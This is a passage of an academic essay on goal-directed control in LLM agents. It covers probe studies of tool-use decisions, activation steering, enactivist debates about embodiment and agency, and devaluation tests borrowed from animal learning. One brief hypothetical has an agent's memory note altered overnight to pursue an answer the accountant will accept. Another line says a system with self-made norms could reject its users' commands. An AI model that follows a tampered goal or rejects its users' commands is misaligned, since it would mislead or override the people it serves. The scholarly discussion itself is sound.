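The probe scored at least 0.83 when Sun and colleagues compared tasks of the same difficulty level, which suggests it detected more than difficulty. It also worked on kinds of task that weren't in its training data, provided they belonged to the same broad category. But it could be relying on visible features, such as the length of a number, rather than on the model's estimate of its own ability.

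Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, used a stricter definition of need. They asked each question ten times without tools, and counted a tool as unnecessary only if the model answered correctly every time. They then offered it a calculator for arithmetic or a search tool for factual questions. The table gives the share of all questions on which each model called a tool unnecessarily or failed to call one it needed:

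| Model | Arithmetic: unneeded call | Arithmetic: missed call | Facts: unneeded call | Facts: missed call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 38.2% | 3.5% | 13.2% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.0% | 14.5% | 23.1% | 18.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.4% | 30.1% | 14.9% | 15.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15.0% | 39.0% | 12.7% | 20.1% |

Some of these mismatches are reasonable choices. A model that answers a question correctly 95% of the time has only a 60% chance of getting it right ten times in a row, so many such questions count as needing a tool. If using a calculator carries no penalty, calling it on a problem the model can usually solve is consistent with the goal of answering correctly. The missed calls are harder to defend. Llama-3.2-3B answered without the calculator on 75% of the arithmetic problems for which it needed one.

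Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict whether the model needed a tool and another to predict whether it would call one. Need was fairly easy to predict for arithmetic but harder for factual questions, whose wording gives little hint of their difficulty. In most cases where the model called a tool it didn't need or failed to call one it did, the first probe had predicted the need correctly. These mismatches occurred even when the probe was confident. In the late layers at the last token of the prompt, the two probes relied on nearly perpendicular directions in the hidden state. Cheng and colleagues take this as evidence of a gap between knowing and doing.

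Perpendicular directions are weak evidence of such a gap. Suppose a hidden state stores the same number twice, as (x, x). If one probe reads the first component and another reads the second, their directions are perpendicular even though the two probes always have the same output. And if a model's calls often disagree with its needs, probes for the two would tend to point in different directions whatever the cause of the disagreement.

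The researchers trained both this probe and Sun and colleagues' on examples labelled with the correct decision, so the probes may also rely on clues that the model never learned to use. These studies show that the information is available inside the model, but not that the model has judged that it needs a tool.

Acting on the probe's output changes behaviour. Cheng and colleagues forced Qwen3-8B to call a tool when the probe predicted a need and blocked the call otherwise. Mismatches fell from 41.6% to 9.4% on new arithmetic problems and from 30.5% to 19.9% on factual questions. These figures measure agreement with the ten-answer definition of need. Sun and colleagues' results are more useful here because they measure whether the final answers were right.

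### The value of an action

A goal-directed agent needs to represent how good each action's outcome would be and act on that information. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of information in Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B.

One of their tasks was to reach a goal on a 5 × 5 grid within 24 moves. The agent could detect obstacles only in the four neighbouring squares, but its prompt included a record of every square seen so far. Luo and colleagues defined the value of a move as

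V(s, a) = −d(sₐ, g),

where sₐ is the square the move leads to, g is the goal and d is the length of the shortest path between them on the known map, with unseen squares treated as free. If moving up would leave three steps to the goal and moving left would leave five, the values are −3 and −5.

A linear probe trained to predict the values of all four moves from the hidden state at the end of the prompt usually ranked the best move first, including when a known obstacle required a detour. A rule based only on straight-line distance to the goal fails in such cases, so the hidden states contained information about paths and not just the goal's position.

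The other task was *WebShop*, the simulated online shop. There, the value of clicking on a product was the average final reward over 40 attempts that the model made after that click. The probe compared the hidden states for two products before the model chose. Luo and colleagues then checked whether the probe and the model made the better choice:

| Task and model | Probe right, model wrong | Model right, probe wrong |
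|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.3% | 1.8% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 37.5% | 0.1% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 34.2% | 0.2% |
| Shop, Qwen2.5-7B | 43.9% | 8.3% |
| Shop, GPT-OSS-20B | 39.8% | 12.7% |
| Shop, Qwen2.5-32B | 39.8% | 9.5% |

Qwen2.5-7B alternated between the same moves in 81.2% of its grid runs, although a probe could identify a best move from its hidden states about 98% of the time. As in the tool studies, the probe was trained on the correct answers, unlike the model. In the shop, matching words between a product and the request are also a strong cue, so the shop result could depend partly on wording.

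To find out whether the information could affect behaviour, Luo and colleagues first changed the hidden state along the direction the probe used. This had small and inconsistent effects on the model's choice. They then developed a method called Natural Value Transport. For the grid, they took pairs of prompts that were identical except that one square was free in one and blocked in the other. They recorded how this changed the values the probe found and how it changed the hidden state, then fitted a matrix B that predicts the second change from the first. To steer the agent, they specified a desired change in value, δv, and added

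d = B δv

to the hidden state, multiplied by a chosen strength. In the late layers, this shifted the models' preferences towards the better action more consistently than the probe's direction did. Random vectors of the same length had no such consistent effect.

Finally, they let the probe pick the better action at each step and used Natural Value Transport to push the model towards it:

| Task and model | Result before | Result after | Runs with loops before | Runs with loops after |
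|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 14% success | 30% | 85% | 64% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 58% success | 64% | 43% | 38% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 59% success | 68% | 41% | 32% |
| Shop, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.473 reward | 0.501 | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| Shop, GPT-OSS-20B | 0.417 reward | 0.458 | 15.5% | 14.9% |
| Shop, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.358 reward | 0.452 | 2.0% | 1.8% |

The grid results come from only 100 maps, so GPT-OSS-20B's gain amounts to six maps. The researchers also replaced any move into a known obstacle or off the grid with the highest-scoring valid move, which may account for some of the improvement. Blocking a square also changes more than the value of a move, so the steering vector may partly encode that the way is blocked.

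Even with these reservations, the steering result is better evidence of a failure to use information than the probe's accuracy alone. Steering didn't require the right answer at each step, and it improved behaviour over whole runs. But Qwen2.5-7B still failed on 70% of maps when guided by a nearly perfect probe, so most of the gap between value and action remained.

### From goal to action

For goals to guide action through attention, a goal must select the relevant information, and that information must then determine what the agent does. If "attention" means attention weights, Chen's results suggest that selecting the information is not enough, but this evidence is weak because most of the failures disappeared when the models wrote freely.

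If attention instead means the selection of information that guides an action, a tool definition with a large weight but no effect on the call didn't receive the agent's attention. The claim still holds, but it becomes circular in the way Hommel and colleagues criticized. To avoid this, we need to measure what the model represents separately from what affects its choice.

Luo and colleagues come closest to doing so. Their grid agent had the map in its prompt, and its hidden states contained enough information to rank the moves, but it often walked back and forth. A goal therefore has to both bring the right information into the model and control how the late layers turn it into an action. Being able to decode a move's value from the hidden states doesn't make the agent's control goal-directed if that value doesn't affect the agent's choice.

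The experiments don't identify what caused the wrong actions. They may have come from a cue-driven habit, since Sun and colleagues' models often called tools on easy questions, as if the presence of a tool were enough to trigger a call. But a model could also be pursuing another outcome, such as greater certainty, or the right value could be influencing its output too weakly.

The gap also varies with the decision. It was large when small models navigated a grid with little or no written reasoning, and when they decided whether they needed a tool at all. When choosing between clearly different tools, models trained to follow instructions did better than Wu and colleagues' reading of their hidden states. All of these models have at most 70 billion parameters, and all are open because the methods need access to a model's internal activity. So if the invoice agent calls web search when it should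 query the ledger, checking whether the agent represents the difference between the two tools is still a worthwhile first step.

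## Whether goal-directed control needs a body

Unless the invoice agent can have a goal that the ledger would serve, it makes no sense to check whether the agent represents the ledger as the right source. Some philosophers and cognitive scientists deny that current software has goals of its own. Many of them take an enactive approach, which holds that minds arise from how living things sustain themselves by interacting with their surroundings.

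### Something at stake

Their argument about goals has four premises:

1. A system has goals of its own only if success and failure make a difference to the system itself.
2. Success and failure make a difference only to a system that has to sustain itself by what it does.
3. Only a self-maintaining body has to do that.
4. A software agent has no such body.

If all four are true, a software agent has only the goals that its designers and users attribute to it.

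Much of the reasoning comes from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*. They set three conditions for agency. The system must define its own boundary with its surroundings, it must be an active source of what passes between the two, and it must regulate this activity by norms of its own. Their model case is a bacterium that swims towards sugar. Its metabolism builds the membrane that separates it from the water, and also makes sugar good for it and certain other chemicals poisonous. Other cases fail at least one condition:

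| Case | Defines its own boundary | Active source | Norm of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kitten that its mother is warming | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bacterium swimming towards sugar | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Being an active source doesn't require much energy. A gliding bird lets the wind carry it and steers with small movements. Someone who dives off a cliff goes through nearly the same physical process on the way down as someone who falls. To capture the difference, Barandiaran and colleagues use three equations, which in simplified form are

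dS/dt = F(S, E)
dE/dt = G(S, E)
Δp = H(S).

S is the state of the agent and E is the state of the environment, and each affects the other. p represents some of the conditions under which they do so, such as whether the diver's feet are on the rock. In the third equation, the agent's own state changes those conditions for a time. Opening a file fits this description. Until the invoice agent opens the old price list, the list's text has no effect on it. Afterwards the text is in the agent's context and can affect every later step.

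Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply the three conditions to ChatGPT. They conclude that it fails the first because people build and maintain it. They also conclude that it fails the condition about norms, because nothing it does puts its existence at risk and because other people chose the error that its training reduces. They think it partly meets the condition about activity. It responds to prompts, but the text it writes becomes part of its own input, and tools and memory give it more influence over what comes next.

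One argument that ChatGPT has no norms of its own is that it can often find errors in its earlier output when asked, but doesn't notice them unprompted. This argument applies better to a chatbot than to an agent with tools. In Parkinson and colleagues' experiments, agents switched tools after an error message without being asked to check. They responded to failure, although that doesn't prove that failure mattered to them.

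### Whether stakes need a body, and goals need stakes

The premise that only a body can supply stakes goes further than these sources do. Barandiaran and colleagues explicitly don't restrict agency to living organisms. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) traces agency from self-maintaining protocells to human autonomy, stages that share a kind of organisation. Barandiaran and Almendros describe a philosopher struggling to get a sentence right. Her goal does little to keep her alive, but it belongs to a network of habits and plans that maintains her identity as a philosopher. If a self-sustaining pattern of habits is enough, software isn't ruled out by its lack of metabolism, and Barandiaran and Almendros leave open whether genuine digital agency is possible. The invoice agent has no such pattern, since a company starts it for one task and it stops once it has answered.

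Goal-directed control probably does not need stakes either. Suppose one invoice agent has to pay €2 a day for its server out of the fees it earns, and a program deletes it if the money runs out. A second agent has the same model and the same context, but a company pays for its server. Both agents choose the ledger query with the same probability, and both switch to another tool if the ledger stops returning useful entries. The first agent has something to lose, at least in a thin sense, but the same information controls the choice in both.

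Having something at stake isn't sufficient for goal-directed control either. A rat with a lever-pressing habit has a living body, but it keeps pressing the lever after the pellet has lost its value.

Much of the disagreement comes from the phrase "value to the agent". It can mean that an outcome is good or bad for the agent, or that the agent gives the outcome weight in choosing. The tests from animal learning measure this weight. A body matters in those tests because eating changes how much weight the rat gives to another pellet. For the invoice agent, a message from the accountant could likewise change the weight it gives to an outcome.

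In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Patrick Butlin argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency, and that those which search ahead through a model of their environment can act for reasons. An enactivist can object that a designer chose the reward, but animals didn't choose what they find rewarding either, since evolution shaped it. A better objection is that most language models stop learning from reward when training ends. After that, the standard of success remains only in the policy it produced and in whatever the context contains.

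Leonard Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* describes agency along several dimensions, including goal-directedness, autonomy, long-term planning and the ability to affect the world directly, rather than as something a system either has or lacks. A system can be high on one dimension and low on another, so an agent that never set its own goals could still be strongly goal-directed. Miehling and colleagues make the same separation in their definition of functional agency, which requires freedom over means but not over ends. For example, the accountant sets the goal, and the agent works out whether to read the ledger or the minutes. A system with functional agency must produce actions that serve an objective, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes.

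Barandiaran and Almendros suggest that software's lack of self-made norms could be a safety feature, because a system able to create its own norms could also reject its users' commands.

### Controlling one's own input

Another argument, about meaning, comes from Giovanni Pezzulo and colleagues (2024), who use active inference in *Generating meaning* to contrast living things with what they call passive AI. An animal acts, its sensations change, and it learns which changes it can bring about. On their account, the animal's understanding of the world grows out of this control, which also determines what is relevant to the animal. A generative model learns from data that others produced, so it can describe how to open a jar without ever having tried to get at the contents.

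Adding pictures to the training data doesn't answer this. Barandiaran and Almendros point out that a model given a photograph analyses a static image. It doesn't look around, so its own actions don't determine what it sees next.

A language model is largely passive when it learns to predict text, but less so in the later stages of training. Reward training in a setting like *WebShop*, the simulated shop, adjusts the policy using the results of the model's own clicks, so the model gets some practice at controlling its input. This may or may not give the word "price" the kind of meaning it has for a shopper.

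In *Does thought require sensory grounding?* (2023), the philosopher David Chalmers disputes the argument's basic premise, arguing that a being could think without any senses. One of his examples comes from the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna, who imagined an adult coming into existence in empty space, seeing and hearing nothing, with no part of the body touching another.

In her master's thesis on embodiment and AI, *An Eye for an 'I'*, Miller (2025) replies that the floating person still has sense organs that happen to receive nothing. She instead imagines a person born without any senses, including the sense of where their limbs are. Such a person might think but couldn't be an agent, because they could never compare the result they expected with what happened. So even if Chalmers is right about thought, an agent may need some input that it can affect.

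How much feedback goal-directed control needs is less clear. Miller herself holds that a blindfolded basketball player can score intentionally without ever learning where the ball went. Similarly, the invoice agent can choose the ledger query for its expected result before seeing any results, using only the tool's description. Feedback matters for acquiring and correcting such knowledge, but a single choice can rely on what the agent already knows.

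### A sense of embodiment

Miller concludes that agency requires a sense of embodiment, though not a physical body. She considers a brain in a vat that receives signals from a simulated world. She doesn't count it as embodied, because it has no control over physical objects, but she does count it as an agent, because the simulation is outside the brain and can contradict its expectations. In a dream, by contrast, the brain generates both the action and its result, so imagining success is the same as succeeding, and the brain's expectations can't be wrong.

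She sometimes describes this requirement as a belief that one has a body, which is too strong for her own examples. She counts AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, as a limited agent because it pursues a win and anticipates how the board will look after a move. Nothing suggests that AlphaGo believes it has a body. Her examples all involve an external world, real or simulated, that can turn out differently from what the system expected. A software agent with tools also has such a world. It might expect the ledger to show the invoice's total of €12,480 and find €11,520 instead.

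*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023) defines agency and embodiment separately. A system has agency if it learns from feedback and selects its outputs to pursue goals. It is embodied if it models how its outputs affect its inputs and uses that model in perception or control. The paper proposes these as indicators of consciousness, so meeting them doesn't establish goal-directed control in the strict sense. But researchers can look for embodiment, as the paper defines it, in software.

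Animals have a mechanism of this kind. As Miller explains, when the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also sends a copy, called an efference copy, to the sensory systems. The animal can then ignore sensations caused by its own movement. For example, if you turn your head and your hair brushes your neck, you don't mistake it for an insect.

Suppose the invoice agent emails the supplier to ask whether €260 came from an old price list. An hour later it searches the mailbox for "old price list", and the first result is its own message. If it treats the message as evidence that the supplier used the old list, it has failed to account for the effect of its own output. If it skips the message and looks for the reply, it may be using a model of how its outputs affect its inputs, or it may just have read the sender's name. An experimenter could test these explanations by removing the sender's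 name.

### Three cases

The arguments about stakes and about control give different results for different kinds of software, such as a chatbot that answers once, the invoice agent with its tools, and the CoinRun video-game agent.

| | Chatbot that answers once | Tool-using agent | CoinRun agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of output on later input | Adds only its own text | Brings in new information | Changes what is on the screen |
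| Can the world contradict its expectations during the task? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does it have to sustain itself? | No | No | No, though its character can die |
| Meets all of Barandiaran's conditions? | No | No, but closer on activity | No, but closer on activity |

The accountant could paste the invoice and the ledger entry into a chatbot and ask why the total is wrong. The model's own text feeds back into it as it writes, but nothing outside the model responds until it finishes, so in this respect it resembles Miller's dreamer. Miller denies that language models are agents at all, because she thinks they produce plausible text without planning for a particular effect. That reasonably describes learning to predict text, but training with rewards can favour an answer for what it achieves.

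The single answer might still be goal-directed. A good model relies on different lines of the same text depending on whether the accountant asks why the total is wrong or what the company expected to pay. But one answer gives an observer very little evidence of goal-directedness.

Pezzulo and colleagues' argument about control counts against the chatbot more than against the tool-using agent, because the agent's query changes its next input, and a surprising ledger entry can change its next query. The argument about stakes applies equally to both, because adding a file reader does not give an agent anything it could lose.

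When CoinRun's character dies, only the episode ends. The policy's weights stay as they were and the next episode starts with a new character, so the agent has less to lose than it seems to. The simulated body does give the agent constant practice in predicting the effects of movement. Yet when Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the agent still moved skillfully but often ran past it. A body can give an agent precise control over its surroundings without determining which outcome the agent pursues.

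### What replaces gaze and reach

A person selects information partly by moving her eyes and hands, and her body limits how much she can do at once. Software has rough equivalents:

| In a person | In a software agent | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze | Queries and file reads | Opening one price list out of 300 files |
| Reach | Tools and permissions | Reading the ledger without being able to correct it |
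| Working memory | Context length | Room for some of the files at a time |
| Energy and time | Compute budget | At most 20 calls for the task |

Miller's account supports this comparison. She argues that the objects through which an agent senses and acts needn't be physically attached to the part that thinks, as with a device that controls lights across a house. Miehling and colleagues likewise treat tools as determining both what an agent can do and what it can observe. If the company removes the file reader, the agent loses both a way of acting and a source of information.

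An agent can also save memory by leaving information in the external world. Miller cites the philosopher Andy Clark's point that a person can leave details in a visual scene and look again when she needs them. Similarly, the invoice agent can keep a file's name in context and open the file when it becomes relevant. If the 300 files average 2,000 tokens each and the context has room for 200,000 tokens of documents, only about 100 files fit at once.

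A tool call is only partly like a glance. When a person turns to look at the door, the desk leaves the centre of her vision, whereas the invoice stays in the agent's context when it opens a contract. The agent has to choose what to keep only as space runs out. A tool call can also do things a glance can't, such as search ten years of entries for one number.

People can learn their bodily limits over many years because those limits are fairly stable, whereas a software agent's limits can change from one task to the next. Miller describes a trained model that struggled with the video game *Breakout* after experimenters moved the paddle slightly up the screen, though people adapted quickly. She suggests that people did better because they use the same body for sensing and control in every task, but accepts that they may just have had more varied experience.

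Unlike the *Breakout* player, a language-model agent can read a description of its new tool before using it. This helps only if the description also covers the limits, and the basic prompt in the failing-source experiments left out the limit on actions. A person usually feels herself tiring before she has to stop, but a software agent may have no sign that its budget is about to run out.

### Where the agent ends

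Skin gives an animal a fairly clear boundary. Barandiaran and Almendros find it hard to say what the system is in ChatGPT's case. It could be the text being processed, the fixed set of operations that transforms it, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever the text is about. Agents with tools add further candidates:

| Boundary | Reason to draw it there | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Training produced it | It serves many users with different goals at once |
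| Model and context | Together they determine the probabilities of the next call | It ends when someone clears the context |
| Memory files as well | They carry a task from one session to another | Other people and programs may edit them |
| The harness as well | It runs the tools and can stop the task | Programmers wrote much of it by hand |

Barandiaran and colleagues take this as a reason to deny that such a system is an agent. A table, a pen and a lamp form a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. If every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, each observer would need another observer, without end, so some agents must define themselves.

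That conclusion is sound, but it doesn't imply that every agent must define itself. The chain can stop with the accountant, who can decide to treat the model and its context as one system, much as people decide what counts as part of a clock. After that, her opinion has no effect on whether changing the unit price in that context would change the next call.

Where we draw the boundary of the agent affects the answers to some questions. In the failing-source experiments, most models didn't stop when the evidence gave them reason to, but the model and harness together did once the harness could force an answer. A claim that "the agent" knows when to stop is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies whether the agent includes the harness. For tool choice, the model and its current context are usually the most useful unit to study, because an experimenter can hold the weights fixed and change one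 piece of text at a time.

Memory files complicate this when a task lasts longer than one context. Barandiaran and Almendros compare a language model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to know what he is doing. Suppose the invoice agent ends a session with the note "Find the true cause of the €260 price", and someone changes it overnight to "Find an explanation the accountant will accept". The next session may pursue the new outcome just as competently. Whether someone has tampered with the agent's goal or given it a new instruction depends on whether the file is part of the agent or part of its environment. Andy Clark and Chalmers argued in 1998 that a notebook can be part of a person's mind if it plays the same role as memory, which would favour counting the file as part of the agent. But the file may also contain text that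 the agent copied from a supplier's email, which is harder to count as part of the agent.

Running several copies of one model has no close parallel in animals. A company could start three copies on invoice 4417, giving one the contracts, one the minutes and one the price lists. The copies share weights, but each has its own context. Miehling and colleagues count other agents as part of an agent's environment, and also treat a group of interacting agents as a system with capabilities of its own. Suppose the third copy finds the old price list after two calls. More reading no longer helps the group, but the other two may keep opening files until the harness passes on the answer, because each still has good reason to in its own context.

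## Tests for goal-directed control in software agents

An agent that keeps opening files after the answer has turned up elsewhere may have a good reason or may be acting out of habit, and its behaviour looks the same in both cases. Psychologists faced this problem with rats that pressed levers for food. They solved it by changing how much the rats valued the food, or whether pressing still delivered it, and watching whether the rats kept pressing.

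### Outcome devaluation

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind for free. One group then acquired an aversion to the earned food, and a control group acquired an aversion to the free food. Researchers can produce such an aversion by making an animal ill after it eats. When returned to the lever, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed it less than the control rats did.

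This procedure, called outcome devaluation, makes an outcome worthless and then checks, without feedback, whether the action that earned it stops. If food had arrived during the test, even a rat acting purely from habit could have learned then that pressing now brought something unpleasant. Without food, a rat will stop pressing only if it combines two things it learned separately: that pressing brings this food and that this food is now bad.

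The control group was necessary because illness or the lack of food might make any rat press less. The control rats had an aversion to a food unrelated to the lever, and later tests confirmed that it was about as strong as the other group's.

According to *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018), rats respond to devaluation after moderate training but keep pressing after extensive training. The researchers tried to produce the same change in people and failed. In one experiment, 74 students learned to press a foot pedal to prevent an electric shock to the left or right wrist. Some had six practice trials and others had 99. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students, which made the pedal for that wrist pointless. Longer practice didn't make students more likely to press it anyway. Four more experiments also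 failed to produce habits through practice, including two attempts to repeat the only human study that had succeeded. A software agent that still responds to devaluation after long training may be no more goal-directed than a person.

*Model-based learning protects against forming habits* (Gillan, Otto and colleagues, 2015) used a design that would be easy to adapt to software. People paid one cent per choice for a chance to win gold coins in one game and silver coins in another, each worth 25 cents. After 200 trials, the researchers announced that the container for one kind of coin was full. Any more coins of that kind were worthless, so playing that game only wasted money. The researchers hid the results of participants' choices for four trials before the announcement and for all the trials after it, so that the two changes didn't come at once. To check that the announcement had worked,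 they also gave participants four seconds to pick up whatever coins they liked from a display.

People who had earlier based their choices on how each game worked, and not just on what had recently been rewarded, adjusted more to the devaluation. This supports using the test as a measure of planning. But as Gillan and colleagues point out, a failure to adjust can come from a strong habit, weak goal-directed control or both. The invoice agent might keep querying the ledger because the word "invoice" triggers the query, or because it never learned what the query returns.

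### Contingency degradation

In contingency degradation, the outcome keeps its value but the action no longer causes it. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* describes the relevant knowledge as two probabilities, that of the outcome if the animal acts and that of the outcome if it doesn't. The contingency is the difference between them:

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action).

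If a pellet arrives in 60% of the minutes in which a rat presses the lever and in none of the others, ΔP is 0.6. If the experimenter then delivers pellets in 60% of the other minutes too, ΔP falls to 0. Pellets still follow presses as often as before, so a rat that only repeats rewarded actions has no reason to stop, but a goal-directed rat can stop because pressing no longer makes a pellet more likely.

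The harness could do the same to the invoice agent by attaching the ledger entry to every question. The entry would then always be in the context, whether or not the agent queried the ledger. The agent would have to learn from experience that the entries arrive without a query, just as a rat has to learn that the pellets are free. The test that follows should again run without feedback.

### Agents that store predictions

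An agent can respond to devaluation without planning. In a survey of how agents can store predictions, Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, describe the successor representation, a record of how often each later state tends to follow the current one. They define it as

M(s, s′) = E[ Σ γᵗ 1(sₜ₊₁ = s′) ],

where 1(…) equals 1 if the agent is in state s′ at that step and 0 otherwise, and γ is the discount factor. To find the value of a state, the agent multiplies each entry by the reward in the corresponding later state and adds up the results.

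*Probabilistic Successor Representations with Kalman Temporal Differences* (2019) discusses an experiment on people that exposes the weakness of this method. Suppose state 1 leads to 3 and then to 5, which pays $10, while state 2 leads to 4 and then to 6, which pays $1. With γ = 0.9, M(1, 5) is 0.9, so state 1 is worth 9 and state 2 is worth 0.9.

The experimenters then made one of two changes. In reward revaluation, state 5 paid $1 and state 6 paid $10. In transition revaluation, state 3 led to 6 and state 4 led to 5. Participants learned about the change without going back to states 1 and 2. After either change, state 2 is the better place to start, but only a planner works this out in both cases:

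| What the agent stores | Values of states 1 and 2 after the rewards change | Values of states 1 and 2 after the transitions change |
|---|---|---|
| The value of each state | 9 and 0.9 | 9 and 0.9 |
| Predicted future states | 0.9 and 9 | 9 and 0.9 |
| Each single step, from which it plans | 0.9 and 9 | 0.9 and 9 |

An agent that stores predictions of which states it will reach can use new rewards immediately. But if the transitions change so that state 1 no longer leads to state 5, the agent keeps predicting that it does until it travels from state 1 again. An experiment that changes only the rewards therefore can't distinguish this agent from a planner.

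People adjusted somewhat to changes in both rewards and transitions, but better to changes in rewards. Their partial success with transitions doesn't prove that they were planning, because the paper describes a probabilistic form of stored prediction that reproduces it. In software, devaluing what a tool returns changes the reward, and swapping what two tools return changes the transitions, so a test needs to include both.

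### Planners that look habitual

A planner can also be mistaken for a habitual agent. In *Model based control can give rise to devaluation insensitive choice* (Garrett, Allan and Daw, 2023), a simulated agent chose every action by planning. It also sorted its experiences into situations, because pressing a lever or eating a pellet might have different effects in different places. The agent learned to press a lever for pellets, then learned that pellets caused illness. It kept pressing the lever if it had learned about the illness in different surroundings.

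The simulation used a reward of 1 for a good pellet and −3 for illness. In a simplified version, suppose the agent believes with probability q that it is in the situation where pellets cause illness. Pressing is then worth

1 × (1 − q) − 3 × q = 1 − 4q,

so it should press as long as q is below 0.25. At the lever, q might be 0.1, which makes pressing worth 0.6. When the experimenter offers pellets without a lever, the surroundings resemble those in which the agent became ill. If q is then 0.9, eating is worth −2.6 and the agent refuses.

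This is a problem for the standard test, because researchers use free food to check that devaluation has worked. A rat that refuses free pellets but keeps pressing the lever for more seems to be acting from habit, yet Garrett and colleagues' planner did the same. The planner could also become less sensitive to devaluation after long training, as real rats do. Similarly, a language model might read a notice that ledger entries are unreliable, interpret it as applying to another department, and reasonably keep using the ledger.

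A planner can also overlook a change if it plans in large steps. Dezfouli, Lingawi and Balleine (2014), in *Habits as action sequences*, argue that practice joins actions into sequences, and that the planner then considers only where a sequence ends, so it won't notice if something in the middle has lost its value. In their experiment with 15 people, participants who had just won and repeated their first choice also tended to repeat their second, even when the first had led somewhere different this time, apparently because they had settled on both choices at the start.

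An agent that writes one program to query the ledger, open a price list and email the supplier could make the same error. On this account, the agent should be insensitive to devaluation only when the devalued result lies inside the sequence, whereas an ordinary habit should persist wherever the result lies. An experimenter can test this by allowing the agent only one call at a time, so that it can reconsider after each result.

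### The test for a controlled variable

The tests from animal learning require an experimenter to guess the outcome an agent is after. Psychologist William Powers's perceptual control theory includes a way to compare guesses. It treats behaviour as a means of keeping a perceived quantity at a desired value. According to The Psychologist, a researcher finds this quantity by disturbing what the subject perceives in various ways and observing the response. If the quantity changes much less than it would have without a response, the subject is probably controlling it. In Powers's early studies, people used a joystick to hold a cursor in place.

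Suppose a purchasing agent keeps a stockroom supplied with paper. The stockroom always holds about 100 boxes at €20 each, worth about €2,000 in total. The agent could be controlling either the number of boxes or their total value.

| Disturbance | If the agent does nothing | If it controls the number of boxes | If it controls the value of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 boxes go missing | 70 boxes, €1,400 | 100 boxes, €2,000 | 100 boxes, €2,000 |
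| The price rises to €25 | 100 boxes, €2,500 | 100 boxes, €2,500 | 80 boxes, €2,000 |

Removing boxes can show that the agent controls something, but not whether it controls the number of boxes or their value. If the stock ends up at 98 boxes, it has changed by 2 instead of the expected 30, a ratio of 0.07, and the ratio for its value is the same. Only the price rise can tell us which one the agent controls. If the value rises by the full €500, the ratio is 1 and the agent isn't controlling value. If it stays at €2,000, the ratio is 0, as we would expect if the agent were controlling value.

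Unlike devaluation, this test needs feedback, because an agent can't correct a disturbance that it can't detect. A thermostat also passes the test when the disturbed quantity is room temperature, although its control isn't goal-directed in the strict sense. The test therefore identifies what an agent keeps steady, which may be only a means to something else. It can also miss a controlled quantity if the agent can't correct the disturbance, for example because the supplier has run out of paper.

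The invoice agent has less to keep steady because its task ends with one answer. One variable it might keep steady is the amount of evidence in its context. If the harness removes three of five supporting entries, the expected loss is three entries, but the actual loss is zero if the agent retrieves them all before answering.

### A proposed design for language models

Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose a way to run a devaluation experiment on a language-model agent but report no results from it. They are interested in compulsive behaviour. In an experiment they cite, patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder more often kept responding for outcomes that had become worthless, and knew less about which outcome each response earned. The patients might have had weak goal-directed control or unusually strong habits.

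In the proposed design, an agent learns by reward to give certain responses to certain cues. One copy trains briefly and an identical copy trains for much longer. The experimenter then devalues an outcome in one of two ways, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase without announcing it, or by telling the agent that the outcome is now worthless. Testing takes place without feedback. If the agent keeps responding, the two explanations predict different results elsewhere:

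| Explanation | Effect of training length | Knowledge of which outcome each response earns | After silencing the link from cue to response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak goal-directed control | The agent persists after brief and long training alike | Poor | It still persists |
| Strong habit | It persists only after long training | Good | It stops |

These predictions address Gillan and colleagues' objection that devaluation alone can't separate the two explanations. The predictions in the last column are the most useful but the hardest to test, because testing them requires an agent whose habits and goal-directed control lie in identifiable parts of the network. Researchers may not be able to separate the two in a language model.

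Language models raise a further problem that rats don't. Their training text includes descriptions of habits, so a model that keeps responding after long training might just be imitating those descriptions. Schulz and Scheuber control for this with a "told copy", which is the same model before the reward training, with that training described in its context. If the told copy also keeps responding, a description is enough to produce the effect, and the experiment can't show that practice was responsible. If it doesn't, the training did something that the description did not.

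That second conclusion holds only if the told copy can use such descriptions, which a small model may ignore. Schulz and Scheuber therefore require the copy to show this ability on a separate task first. The control also leaves one gap. Reward training might strengthen a character that the model learned from text, such as a stubborn clerk, and a told copy might not adopt that character just from reading the history. Schulz and Scheuber reviewed 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or induced comparable states in them. None of the studies of text-trained machines had used a told copy.

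An experimenter can devalue an outcome by announcing the change or by making it silently, and the two methods test slightly different things. An announcement works through the model's context, so its effect disappears when a new conversation starts. A silent change has to work through further training, in which the agent must encounter the worthless outcome without performing the old action. Otherwise, the experimenter is directly training the agent to stop performing that action.

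### Related experiments on language models

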